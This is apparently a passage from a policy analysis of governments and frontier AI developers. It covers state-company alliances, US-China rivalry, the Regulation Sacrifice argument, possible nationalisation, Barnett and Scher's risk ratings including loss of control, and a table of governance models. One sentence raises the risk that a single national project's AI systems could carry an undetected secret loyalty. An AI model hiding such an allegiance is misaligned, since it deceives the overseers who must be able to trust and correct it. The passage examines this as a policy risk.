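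In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer fears that government and Big Tech are merging in the United States. He describes technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state and now want to run it. His main example is Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election and then received wide authority over the federal government while keeping his companies. Dalrymple also points to the US Army, which in June 2025 made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit.

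*Silicon Sovereigns* notes that Musk's time in government was short. The following year, the Pentagon banned one of the leading developers. These events suggest unstable alliances more than a single ruling group. Shared ownership might last longer than these alliances. In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies, and his administration had already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned shares in a developer would profit from its growth, much as Parliament once shared in the East India Company's revenue.

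If the state and the company did merge, asking whether the state led or lagged would make little sense, because an early rule might be one the company wanted. The models would still apply to the parts of government outside the alliance, including courts, legislatures and, in America, state governments.

### Rivalry between states

Many officials argue that if their country restrains its AI companies, a rival will overtake it. Developers say the same. OpenAI told the American government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three assumptions.

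- A temporary gain in speed produces a lasting lead.
- Regulation slows innovation considerably.
- A lead without safeguards makes a country safer.

He rejects the first because other countries catch up within months. On the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. On the third, he thinks deregulation would make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons harder to prevent, and would later encourage countries to deploy systems they could not control.

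Abiri's first point is his strongest, but it weakens the case for one country acting alone. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, American safety rules will not keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long. The evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from environmental law, where companies had years to redesign their products.

Rivalry has not prevented China or the European Union from regulating AI, although the EU had fewer leading developers to lose. It seems to make governments less willing to pass rules that would slow development and more willing to pass rules that keep the technology from foreigners. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a rule of this kind. Johansen and Kruck's model also predicts strict control in these conditions.

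Controls on foreigners can make it harder to agree on safety rules. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese officials will read American controls as proof that American laboratories are part of a military project, while Americans read China's supervision of its companies the same way. Foreign customers may also turn to freely available Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off. The article favours narrow talks on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and incident reports. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but neither step limits what a developer may build.

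### Can states still master companies?

Dalrymple thinks governments can control powerful companies but lack the nerve. Britain eventually absorbed the East India Company, China halted Ant Group's listing, and the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic convinced him that the American state "retains the whip hand" when it wants to use it. He also stresses that control can come far too late. By his count, Britain took 85 years to master the East India Company, after three interventions by Parliament, a famine, a bankruptcy and a huge uprising, and by then the damage to India was done.

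Some of his comparisons exaggerate how powerful technology companies are. He compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's yearly output, but market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. His comparison of political influence is more troubling, because about 40 per cent of MPs owned East India Company shares, so many of the people who had to restrain the Company would have lost money by doing so.

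In 2021 Bremmer described a "technopolar" world, in which a few technology companies shape economies and politics alongside states. He thought this world might develop in one of three ways. Companies might displace governments as the main authorities over a global digital economy, governments might reassert control and divide the internet between them, or state power might give way altogether to an order led by companies. He considered Musk's decisions about Starlink in Ukraine a clear example of technology companies' power. By 2025 he thought the result was a mixture, with China's government controlling its technology companies, a few American companies increasingly influencing their own government, and most other countries depending on one side or the other.

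The speed of the order against Anthropic's models counts against Bremmer's claim that no government can move fast enough to restrain AI companies. The order fits his later view better, because nobody outside the government could tell whether it served the public. Dalrymple's related point about the Pentagon shows that a state can control a company without making anyone safer. He contrasts Parliament, which intervened in 1773 to restrain a company's violence, with the Trump administration, which intervened to remove limits a company had placed on the use of force.

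### Should governments take over AI development?

Governments can take control of a company without owning it, and The Cairo Review argues that the United States has begun to. It describes a gradual escalation. First the government requires information and tests, then it controls access to risky models, and then it brings developers into classified work and directs some of their computing. Outright seizure would come only if these measures failed or after a crisis. The article lists four possible triggers:

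- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger
- a large advance that officials discover too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough, or some similar shock from abroad

A formal takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability, patents and the constitution. China faces fewer legal obstacles but also has less need for a takeover, since it can already steer companies through licences, Party branches and access to computing power. Its officials also have reason to fear that a takeover would drive away the engineers who make the companies useful.

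Barnett and Scher consider a larger plan, in which the American government runs a single national project and tries to control AI development worldwide. The project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from terrorists. It could also start an arms race, and whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of each kind of disaster in four possible futures.

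| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

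These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the halt they favour scores best partly because they assume countries manage to enforce it. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to bring about.

Forethought opposes a single AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Several competing developers can check one another's systems, but there might be nobody outside a single project with the skill to detect a secret loyalty in its systems. The head of the project, or the president above it, would also be well placed to use the project against everyone else. If the state absorbed the developers, it would end their private power but give the same power to officials.

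Automating AI research could make a takeover more tempting to governments. Today, a government that seized a laboratory would risk losing the researchers who know how to improve its models. If AI did most of the research, the government would need far fewer of them, so a takeover would be easier and would also give the government more power than it would today.

### The models and their assumptions

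The table below applies to the American government in December 2026. A dash means a model does not need the assumption. The marks in a column sometimes differ because the models need different versions of the same assumption. For instance, preventive action requires a government that can replace one company, while delegation requires one that can eventually do the industry's work itself. The table omits structural dependence because that model describes what happens when a government cannot manage without the companies.

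| Model | Slow growth | Many people needed | Assets within reach | State can manage alone | Survivable warnings | Different interests | Rivalry allows restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Uncertain | – | Holds | Fails | Uncertain | – | – |
| Dilemma of control | Uncertain | – | – | – | Uncertain | – | – |
| Laws after crises | Uncertain | – | – | – | Holds so far | – | Uncertain |
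| Capture | – | – | – | – | – | Uncertain | – |
| Regulators instead of courts | Uncertain | – | Holds | – | – | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Countervailing power | Uncertain | Holds for now | – | – | Uncertain | Uncertain | – |
| Preventive action | – | – | Holds | Holds for one company | – | Uncertain | – |
| Obsolescing bargain | Fails | – | Holds | Fails | – | Uncertain | – |
| Leung's model | – | – | – | – | Holds so far | Uncertain | – |
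| Competence–control trade-off | – | – | – | – | – | Uncertain | Holds for limits on foreign access |
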